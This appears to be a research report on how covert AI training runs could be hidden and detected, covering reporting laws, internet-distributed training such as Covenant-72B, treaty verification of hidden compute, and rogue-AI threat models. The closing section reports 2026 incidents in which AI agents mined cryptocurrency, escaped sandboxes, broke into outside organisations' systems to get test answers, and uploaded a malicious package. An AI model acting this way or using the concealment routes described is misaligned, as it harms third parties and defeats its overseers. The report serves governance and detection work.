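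| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Over 10^26 operations; incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

A law that requires developers to report their own training runs will not reveal a covert one, because its operator will not comply. Reporting by cloud providers does not depend on the operator's cooperation. The Malaysian data centre knew that one customer had rented about 300 servers, and a law could have required it to report this.

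Defenders of self-reporting can reply that the requirement helps even when a developer ignores it. Without a reporting law, training a model is legal, so a provider or inspector who discovers a training run has no reason to act. If the law requires a notice and none was filed, the run is a breach, and a regulator has grounds to demand documents, question the directors and order the work to stop. A front company's lawyer or landlord also has more to lose, and may ask questions if silence could involve them in an offence.

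That argument holds only for a regulator who has already found the run. In Memphis somebody saw the turbines, and in Malaysia somebody noticed the missing electricity, before the broken rules made it possible to act. The argument is even weaker under the AI Act, because a model kept for private use may not require a notice, so a regulator who discovered the run might have no breach to act on.

If the covert operator owns its chips, a rule that cluster owners must report relies on the operator to report itself. Only a seller, landlord or electricity supplier could then report from outside, and none of the rules in the table requires them to name the user of the chips. Third-party reports would also depend on know-your-customer checks, which a properly registered front company could pass, as the company in Kuala Lumpur did.

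The threshold would also have to be much lower. To catch a 10^25-operation run lasting 100 days on H100s, a rule requiring clusters to be reported would need to start at about 2.9×10^18 operations per second, 34 times lower than the executive order's figure. The burden would probably be manageable, because the world's AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100s, would make up at most about 5,200 clusters of that size, and many of them belong to the same few companies. Most reports would concern ordinary businesses and contain commercial secrets that the government would have to protect.

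If developers declared their training runs and cloud providers declared their large customers, a regulator could compare the two lists and spot a customer with 2,900 linked chips, no declared model and no other explanation. The EU already collects notices from developers. Cloud companies have the customer data in their billing records, but neither the AI Act's notice nor the data-centre register includes it.

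## Training over the internet and the case of Covenant-72B

Comparing declared runs with lists of large cloud customers works only if a run uses one block of linked chips. Since 2023, researchers have learned to split a run among separate groups of chips connected over the ordinary internet, so its operator could look like many small customers. The best-documented large example is Covenant-72B, a language model finished by March 2026. Its developers trained it openly and published details that show what a split run needs and who could see it.

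### Why pretraining needs fast links

In ordinary pretraining, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups pool their corrections, called gradients, before every update so that the copies stay identical. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange is as large as the model.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over a home connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, and its training took about 235,000 updates. If each update required exchanging a 32-bit number for every parameter, each exchange would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

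DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, avoids most of this traffic. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. All groups start from the same copy of the model, and each trains alone on its own text for a set number of steps, often 30 to 500. Each group then works out how far its parameters have moved, and the groups exchange and average only these net changes:

new parameters = old parameters − α × average of (old parameters − each group's parameters)

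α sets how much of the average change to apply. DiLoCo also carries over part of earlier changes, which improves the result. Every group then starts the next round with the same model. With 500 steps per round, the groups exchange data 500 times less often, and quality fell only slightly in the original experiments.

Quality falls as the number of groups grows, because their copies of the model drift apart while they work alone. Going from one group to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 groups, Epoch AI estimates that a run would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised one, though nobody has tested anywhere near that many groups.

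Later methods also reduce the data sent in each exchange. Groups can send each number with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips wait less.

### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, linked together at one site. At most 20 participants could contribute to a round, and on average 16.9 did, or about 135 chips at eight each. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

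In each round, each participant's chips trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. Participants then uploaded their changes to the model to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and software called Gauntlet chose which to use. Gauntlet measured how much a participant's changes improved the model's predictions on samples of text. To catch copying, it also checked whether the improvement was greater on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. All participants then downloaded the chosen changes. This exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

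To compress the changes, the software divides them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much.

A full set of compressed changes is about 2 GB, and each participant had to download up to 19 sets from the others. Doing that in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which don't fit their other figures unless they meant megabytes. By this calculation, the participants had connections more typical of a data centre than a home, and each downloaded about 2 TB a day.

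The size of the run follows from the counting method:

6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8×10^23 FLOP

Training Covenant-72B took about as much compute as 140 H100s would provide in 100 days, roughly a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. At the pace described in the Covenant-72B paper, the run would take about 81 days without interruptions. It started on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, and the paper came out the following March, so there were probably delays. According to the paper, low participation forced the team to lengthen its schedule.

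### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in conventional data centres and released in 2023. Covenant-72B did better on two of seven tests and worse on five, though most of the gaps were only a few points. Its best result was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores about 25%. Their comparison also includes K2, a model trained centrally with a similar number of FLOP.

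| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score | Where trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 32.7% | Over the internet |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2% | Over the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1% | Over the internet |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5% | One cluster |
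| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6% | Data centres |

Covenant-72B had the advantage of newer training data than Llama 2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the run. But it shows that a divided run can produce a model about as good as one from a centralised run of similar size. Jack Clark's newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the result as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 and might find old-fashioned in 2026.

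Covenant-72B is also a reason for caution about this report's earlier estimate that three years of better methods could cut the computing needed to match GPT-4 to 8×10^23 FLOP. It used more than half that amount and performed close to Llama 2, well short of GPT-4. An operator without the best methods and data may need far more computing than the average trend suggests.

INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, was an earlier test of DiLoCo over the internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training by up to 14 groups on three continents, with computing supplied by 30 organisations. The groups exchanged their changes to the model only every 100 steps and used 8 bits per number instead of 32, which together cut traffic 400-fold. Each exchange took about 8 minutes and followed 38 minutes of training. Covenant-72B's exchanges took about a seventh as long, even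 though its model was seven times larger.

### Larger claims since then

Several groups have announced bigger models without giving the token counts needed to calculate the size of the runs. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, and says it is now retraining the model in public. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model that reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. Victor's newsletter *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines. A short run at that size shows that the software works, but takes few FLOP.

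Covenant AI's team left Bittensor about six weeks after its success. The remaining participants planned a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a company blog. That summer they released a much smaller model, with 10 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how participants improved it in a 70-day competition, in which a new version replaced the best one only if it predicted text better.

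*Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a different approach that lets weaker machines take part. The model itself is split, so each participant holds only one part and passes intermediate results to the next. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them using consumer graphics chips and internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. That comes to 2.6×10^22 FLOP, which 19 H100s could have done in the same time.

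As of December 2026, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed training run over the internet whose size can be calculated. Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as many FLOP.

### How fast internet runs are growing

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, against about fivefold a year for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth has been slower, at a little over fivefold a year, since Covenant-72B used eight times the FLOP of INTELLECT-1 about 15 months later. No clearly larger decentralised run has followed.

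The gap between Covenant's network and the largest AI data centres may also be wider than Epoch AI estimated. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than those data centres. The batch sizes and round times in the Covenant paper imply about 8×10^16 FLOP/s, which would make the network more than 3,000 times slower.

Epoch AI looked at earlier projects that pooled other people's machines to estimate how far such networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would use about 2×10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI computing for a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that slow connections will probably not prevent much larger training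 runs over the internet, but their organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips to match the largest companies this decade.

But Folding@home and Bitcoin grew by recruiting in public. A covert operator could not advertise for volunteers without revealing the run, so it would have to buy or rent most of its machines.

### Linked data centres are a different matter

Large companies have other reasons to divide a run, mainly that it is hard to get enough power in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across a company's own clusters from community training over the internet.

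Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines how a company could do a 10 GW training run by building data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The run would use 5×10^28 FLOP over 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The sites would exchange full gradients at every step, as chips in a single cluster do, and each step would take about 5 seconds. To keep the exchange under a quarter of a second, the company would need 4,800 km of dedicated fibre carrying 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

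Even so, it expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives another reason to divide a run. When one chip fails in an ordinary run, all the others may have to wait. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single group did useful work 40% of the time, while 16 groups that could continue without one another did so 86% of the time.

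Splitting a training run across these 23 sites would not help a company hide it, because each site would be larger than the average one on Epoch AI's satellite map and laying the fibre between them would require digging trenches. Only the slower methods, which need no special cables, make small sites useful.

### What small sites could do together

Robi Rahman's 2026 paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds by simulation that clusters each below every proposed registration limit, including the strict ones in draft treaties, could together train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP at about three times the cost of training at one site. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development.

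The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 groups and models of up to 16 billion parameters, so its larger results are extrapolations. Covenant-72B supports part of the simulation, since the run achieved more compression than Rahman had assumed. But nobody has shown that the method works at 10^25 FLOP, which is 21 times the computing used for Covenant-72B. Rahman also finds that the resulting model would usually be worse than one trained at a single site with the same amount of computing, and that costs rise steeply for larger runs.

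Rahman rates four countermeasures as the most effective:

- Chip tracking, with a register of owners and checks on location. A divided run needs more chips than a single site, so it is harder to supply from unregistered ones.
- Whistleblower programmes. More sites need more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties, offers a model.
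- Limits on unregistered hardware that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Rahman estimates that adding memory would raise the cost of a covert 10^25 run by about half.
- Ordinary intelligence and police work, such as tracing payments and purchases and inspecting sites at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year on similar terms.

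Rahman expects chip tracking and whistleblowers to work well against private groups and less well against governments. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to work poorly, because most traffic is encrypted and a run split across sites need not use more than an ordinary connection. Covenant-72B's 2 TB of traffic a day would have stood out on a household line but hardly at all on a data centre's.

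Whistleblowers remain a smaller threat to a rogue AI than to a company, since a technician who installs one server for a front company may see even less of the project than an electrician who wires a whole data hall. A run that can continue through failures can also continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites at the same time.

### Whether few actors could do it

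Heim and Pilz were more reassuring in March 2025. They told Transformer that only about a dozen companies could host a frontier run, and that governments could follow those companies' chip purchases even if the chips went to many sites. The cost and the shortage of sites and chips made a secret network unlikely, and building the fibre links would attract attention. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

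The later runs support this for frontier models. The largest internet run is 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4, and the consumer machines in the Pluralis run did about a 20,000th of Grok 4's computing. The planned trillion-parameter model also suggests that announcing such a run is easier than gathering the chips.

The argument that a covert run would be noticed mostly fails at smaller sizes. Covenant-72B needed no new fibre or large building, and it had at least 70 participants, many of them anonymous. Eight B200s cost roughly $300,000 if they are priced like the chips in xAI's Colossus, and thousands of businesses could afford that. A government that watched a dozen companies would have missed the run if its organisers had not publicised it.

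There is little evidence about runs between these sizes, around 10^25 FLOP. An operator would need many more sites than Covenant had, or bigger ones, and at Rahman's threefold cost the hardware for a 100-day run would cost about $300 million instead of about $100 million. Most private groups couldn't afford that, but it is less than the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case spent on servers.

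Transformer's warning about reinforcement learning has held up. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems while a smaller set updated a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those training the model, and they could use a slightly outdated copy of it, so slow links mattered little. The run skipped pretraining by starting from an existing model, and a covert operator could do the same.

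### Who loses sight of a divided run

Satellite mapping cannot find sites this small, since an eight-chip server fits in a single rack. Electricity suppliers are little more likely to notice one, because it draws only a little over 10 kW, less than a quarter of the load of a typical mining house in Johor, and its operator would have no need to steal the power.

The eight chips inside each server still train in the ordinary way and exchange data constantly. The chip-counter classifier did well on groups of that size, so a hosting company that manages its customers' machines could probably recognise one server's part of a divided run as training.

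A host would have trouble recognising that one participant's computing was part of a larger training run. A participant who stayed for all of Covenant-72B would have done about 2.8×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/35 of the 10^24 at which Seferis and Fist would label a job. Low-communication training also removes most of the traffic their method uses to link jobs. Hosts would have to compare who their customers are and who pays, which has the same weaknesses as customer checks. Cloudflare was better placed than any host to recognise the run, because every participant's changes to the model passed through its storage at regular intervals, in files of nearly the same size.

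Chip sellers and banks lose the least visibility when a run is divided among sites, because dividing it takes more chips and more money. An operator spending three times the cost of one site places more orders, pays more landlords and signs more contracts, each of which leaves a record with another party. If one front company places all the orders, the seller sees the full quantity, however many buildings the chips go to. If several fronts share the orders, each order for a few servers looks routine, and the bank holding the account that funds them all has the best view of the total.

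## How much computing a government could hide

A government can order the chip sellers, banks and electricity suppliers in its country to keep quiet, so it could hide a large training run more easily than any private group could. Researchers who design international AI agreements have tried to estimate how much computing a government could hide, because an agreement to limit AI would put honest countries at a disadvantage if one member ran a secret project. Their estimates are for a very capable operator trying to evade a very determined search. A rogue AI would have fewer ways to hide, but nobody is currently searching that hard.

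### What a treaty would have to find

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that inspectors would have to check two things: that each country uses its declared computing as it says it does, and that it has no undeclared computing. A country that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught, so the treaty would be about as reliable as the weaker check.

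Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for undeclared sites is the weakest check. Inspectors can watch each chip in a data centre they know about and, as a last resort, cut the building's power. New chips come from a few factories, which a treaty could monitor or even close. If smaller training runs become dangerous, neither task gets much harder, but inspectors would also have to look for smaller hidden sites, which are harder to find.

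If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only once, for chips sold before the treaty began. The amount of computing a government could hide would then depend mostly on how many chips it could set aside before signing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft sets three limits:

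- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored site.

MIRI's proposed ban is the strictest of the four bans that Koopmanschap and Barten found in eight proposals. The other three start at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3×10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal under MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

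Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 19 kW, less than half the load of a mining house in Johor. At 40% utilisation they would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the limit on cluster size makes the ban on runs that large much easier to enforce. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a run needs approval, in 18 days. An owner could therefore use an unmonitored cluster to carry out a run without the required approval.

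Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining police and intelligence work with sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and informers. They believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will does not exist.

### The estimate in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how much computing a country could hide. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040.

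Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two countries would find the chips. Its author, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the scenario's text. Most chips are in data centres so large that their power use reveals them, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help find the rest. The AI Futures Project expects these methods to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. Alexander says the monitoring equipment for those sites would take another one to two years to develop.

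A supplement to the scenario estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is in this range. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

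In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The table applies the percentages to that total and to the 15 million that existed at the end of 2025. It also includes the two other figures the project has used. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Figure | Share of world total | H100-equivalents in the scenario | Same share of the 2025 total | FLOP in 100 days, in the scenario |
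|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 15,000 | 7×10^26 |
| Amount in the story | 0.25% | 500,000 | 37,500 | 1.7×10^27 |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 112,500 | 5.2×10^27 |
| Top of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 210,000 | 9.7×10^27 |

The group's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. In one branch of the story, the secret project has 500,000. Both figures are within the range. Alexander's 98.5% leaves 1.5% of chips unfound, or 3 million, which is just above the top of the range and so closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

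Even the bottom of the range could exceed Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The AI Futures Project is less alarmed by this than one might expect because it compares the hidden project with everyone else's. About half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, which is 200 times as much computing as a hidden project with 500,000 would have. Plan A also restricts the development of better training methods while letting monitored computing grow, because new methods spread to a covert project and chips do not. Alexander reports that the group expects a project with the hidden 1.5% to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

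These numbers depend heavily on judgement. A longer head start or a less competent searcher would raise them. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, because the United States might strongly suspect a violation long before it could prove one. The group says that its members disagreed about covert projects and that more work could improve the estimate considerably.

### What deliberate hiding changes

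Koopmanschap and Barten take a simpler approach and arrive at similar sizes. They conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner makes a serious effort to hide it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. In 100 days, such sites could complete training runs of 3.5×10^25 to 3.5×10^26 FLOP. The low end is more than was used to train GPT-4, and the high end is about 70% of what was used to train Grok 4.

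They rate three ways of finding a site from outside: satellites, aircraft and electricity records. At 100,000 H100-equivalents, all three work if the owner is not hiding the site, but only partly if the owner is. At 10,000, none works against an owner determined to hide it. The only upper limit they give on hidden computing is the million or so untraced chips.

Applying the shares in Plan A to the 2025 total gives 15,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, which overlaps with this range. This overlap only weakly supports either estimate, because neither group could test its method on a real hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten say there is little research on active concealment.

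Governments also have ways of powering a site that private groups lack. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. A country with a naval reactor programme might therefore power a large site without using its public grid.

### Six layers of checking

Because any one method can fail, Baker and colleagues propose six that rely on different things. Each of these "layers" is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully developed.

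| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | A signed record of the code and data the chip has run | Hackers can probably defeat the features in current chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | A sample of the traffic, to compare with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Imprecise, so small undeclared jobs can escape |
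| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff, on any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the suspect's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Because taps and sensors cannot find a hidden site, Baker and colleagues also propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners scrap them. They also suggest making chips or servers that stop working unless they regularly receive a licence, so that a hidden cluster would soon be useless even if nobody found it.

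Locks built into chips would be a strong safeguard, but they depend on hardware that hackers cannot break, and security hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Replacing 4 million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion, and chips already in a hidden site when the treaty began would not have the new locks.

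Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public records and inspections of suspicious buildings only as supplements, because a careful operator can get around them. These methods can still help indirectly, since an unusual site may need specialist contractors, and each additional company adds people who might talk.

The three layers that depend on people are closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have spies, informers and interviews in place within a year. The technical layers need years of development, and nobody has yet built or tested many of their parts.

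### Whether somebody would talk

A secret is more likely to leak the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it. Suppose that each person involved has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing the project to a foreign government, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.999^(people × years)

| People who know | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
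| 10 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration. At 0.01%, the chance of a leak among 300 people over ten years would be 26% instead of 95%. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI alone, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government would choose loyal staff, watch them and tell as few people as possible, so it would probably stay near the top of the table. A single report would give investigators a lead but would seldom prove a violation.

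Members of the AI Futures Project think that other countries would very likely discover a project of the size they describe by 2040, even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors. One critic in the online debate about Plan A puts the chance that spies would expose a covert project at over 70%. The critic adds that two governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty would probably not want a secret project, and would expect the other side to bomb one it discovered. Hidden chips also wear out, perhaps after about five years, and a treaty that controlled new chips would leave the project without replacements.

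Another participant replied that countries that fear AI would still be tempted to cheat, because each would gain from having a slightly more powerful AI than its rival, however low the agreed limit. That incentive seems real, though a country that expected to be caught might still resist it.

Nuclear inspections offer some evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own work. These services therefore find some secret programmes that inspectors miss, but the record cannot show how many programmes both have missed.

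Informers are least useful for detecting small projects, which need few people. Alexander expects the treaty to last only a limited time. Once a dangerous AI needs only the sort of hardware a university owns, he writes, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and countries that distrust each other could no longer rely on a deal. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a training method so efficient that limits on giant data centres would not prevent a catastrophe. The group replied that Plan A does try to slow such discoveries.

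### How far this applies to a rogue AI

A rogue AI has almost none of the advantages that make a government hard to catch. A government can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace, but local police can get a warrant to search a warehouse run by the AI's front company. China has its own chip designers and factories, so it could try to divert chips before they entered any foreign sales record. A front company has to buy or rent chips from someone else.

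Accusing a company also requires less proof than accusing a government. The United States would want unambiguous evidence before it accused China of breaking a treaty, because a false accusation could end the agreement. A regulator who suspected a small cloud company could send an inspector, and if the suspicion was wrong, the regulator would have to do little more than apologize. Nearly every government would also want to find a rogue AI, so the country where it was hiding would probably help.

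A rogue AI may still be better able than a government to keep a secret, since it would need few people. If ten people did the physical work, the table above gives a 5% chance of a leak over five years, even if they knew what they were working on. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AIs that do engineering work to report violations, but a rogue AI's own copies presumably would not report them.

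A government could also train a model with much less computing than these studies consider. A 10^25 FLOP run on 2,900 H100s would use about 0.02% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, a fifth of the smallest share in the Plan A range. Baker and colleagues design their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months. That would barely include this run, and it would exclude the 10^24 FLOP run on 290 chips. Only MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is low enough to cover both.

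All of these estimates also assume a search that did not exist when the researchers made them. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 survey compares proposals, and the treaty in Plan A is fictional. The table shows the proposed search alongside what governments and researchers do now.

| Task | Under the proposed treaties | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips already sold | Governments collect sales records and assign police and intelligence agencies to find the rest | Epoch AI infers owners from public evidence |
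| Following new chips | Inspectors track them from the factory to a monitored site | Exporters record the end user that the buyer names |
| Entering a suspicious site | Inspectors can demand access at short notice | Officials visit some buyers during export investigations |
| Hearing from staff | Protected channels and regular contact with inspectors | Separate schemes, such as the EU's whistleblower tool |
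| Smallest site covered | 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft | About 390 H100s, in the EU's register of data centres |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is about 4% of the world's total at the time, three times the top of the Plan A range. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because smuggled chips are not necessarily in hidden sites and many may be doing ordinary commercial work. But they suggest that many more chips can be diverted when export controls are the only obstacle.

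A search backed by a treaty would probably find a rogue AI's front company through the chip seller's customer list. If the company had bought 2,900 chips before the treaty began, it would be on that list and would have to show an inspector where the chips were and what they were being used for. Without a treaty, the seller would still have the record, but no one would have a duty to follow it up.

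## AI agents that used computers without permission

A rogue AI might also use other people's computers instead of buying chips. Since late 2025, several developers have reported small-scale cases of AI agents using computers without permission. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks on a computer, for example by running programs and using websites. As far as the reports show, none of the agents involved was training a model, and most were trying to finish a task their developer had set. But the reports do record who noticed the agents and how long it took.

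### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

The case closest to a stolen training run involved ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the team's training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach the company's internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining traffic.

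The team first suspected an intruder or a misconfigured filter. When the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, the team compared the alert times with the agent's records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, although no task required them.

The team writes that the mining diverted chips from training and raised its costs. It gives no dates or number of chips or hours, so outsiders can't tell how long the mining went on before the first alert. It says the first sign was forbidden traffic flagged by the firewall, rather than anything in the training curves, which record a model's progress. A miner has to exchange data with the outside world, but a training job inside one cluster can run for weeks with very little outside traffic, so the same firewall might not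 have flagged it.

The team blames reinforcement learning for the episode but describes it in the part of the paper about collecting training examples. The team also used other models for that work, including Anthropic's Claude, so the agent may not have been ROME. According to a later post on X attributed to the team, a model doing a security audit had been investigating unusual processor use and had set up a simulated miner as a suspicious process to examine. If so, the agent may have mined little or nothing. No one appears to have independently checked either version.

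Outsiders were slow to notice even after the team published its paper in December 2025. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) covered the paper on 7 March, more than two months later.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The table lists the 2026 incidents for which the developer or the victim has published dates. The delay is the time from the first unauthorised act until anyone noticed.

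| Incident | When it happened | First to notice | Delay | When the victim learned who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 27 July; Anthropic had not reached one of the three by 30 July |
| OpenAI agents misusing a server inside OpenAI | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | About 2 weeks | OpenAI was the victim |
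| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | 54 days | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | At most 4.5 days | 20 July |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, noticed an intrusion fastest. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own anomaly detection, which uses language models to pick out real threats among routine security signals, caught the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first action to 02:28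 UTC on 9 July and the last to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off access. OpenAI dates the break-in to the production systems from 11 July, which would make the delay about two days.

Those two days fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it, but when it published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems, which staff did not at first connect to the attack. A day later, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, they found Hugging Face passwords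 and keys among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the operator by comparing their records, 11 days after the agents' first action.

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access and broke into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

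In one of these incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the checks led anyone to Claude.

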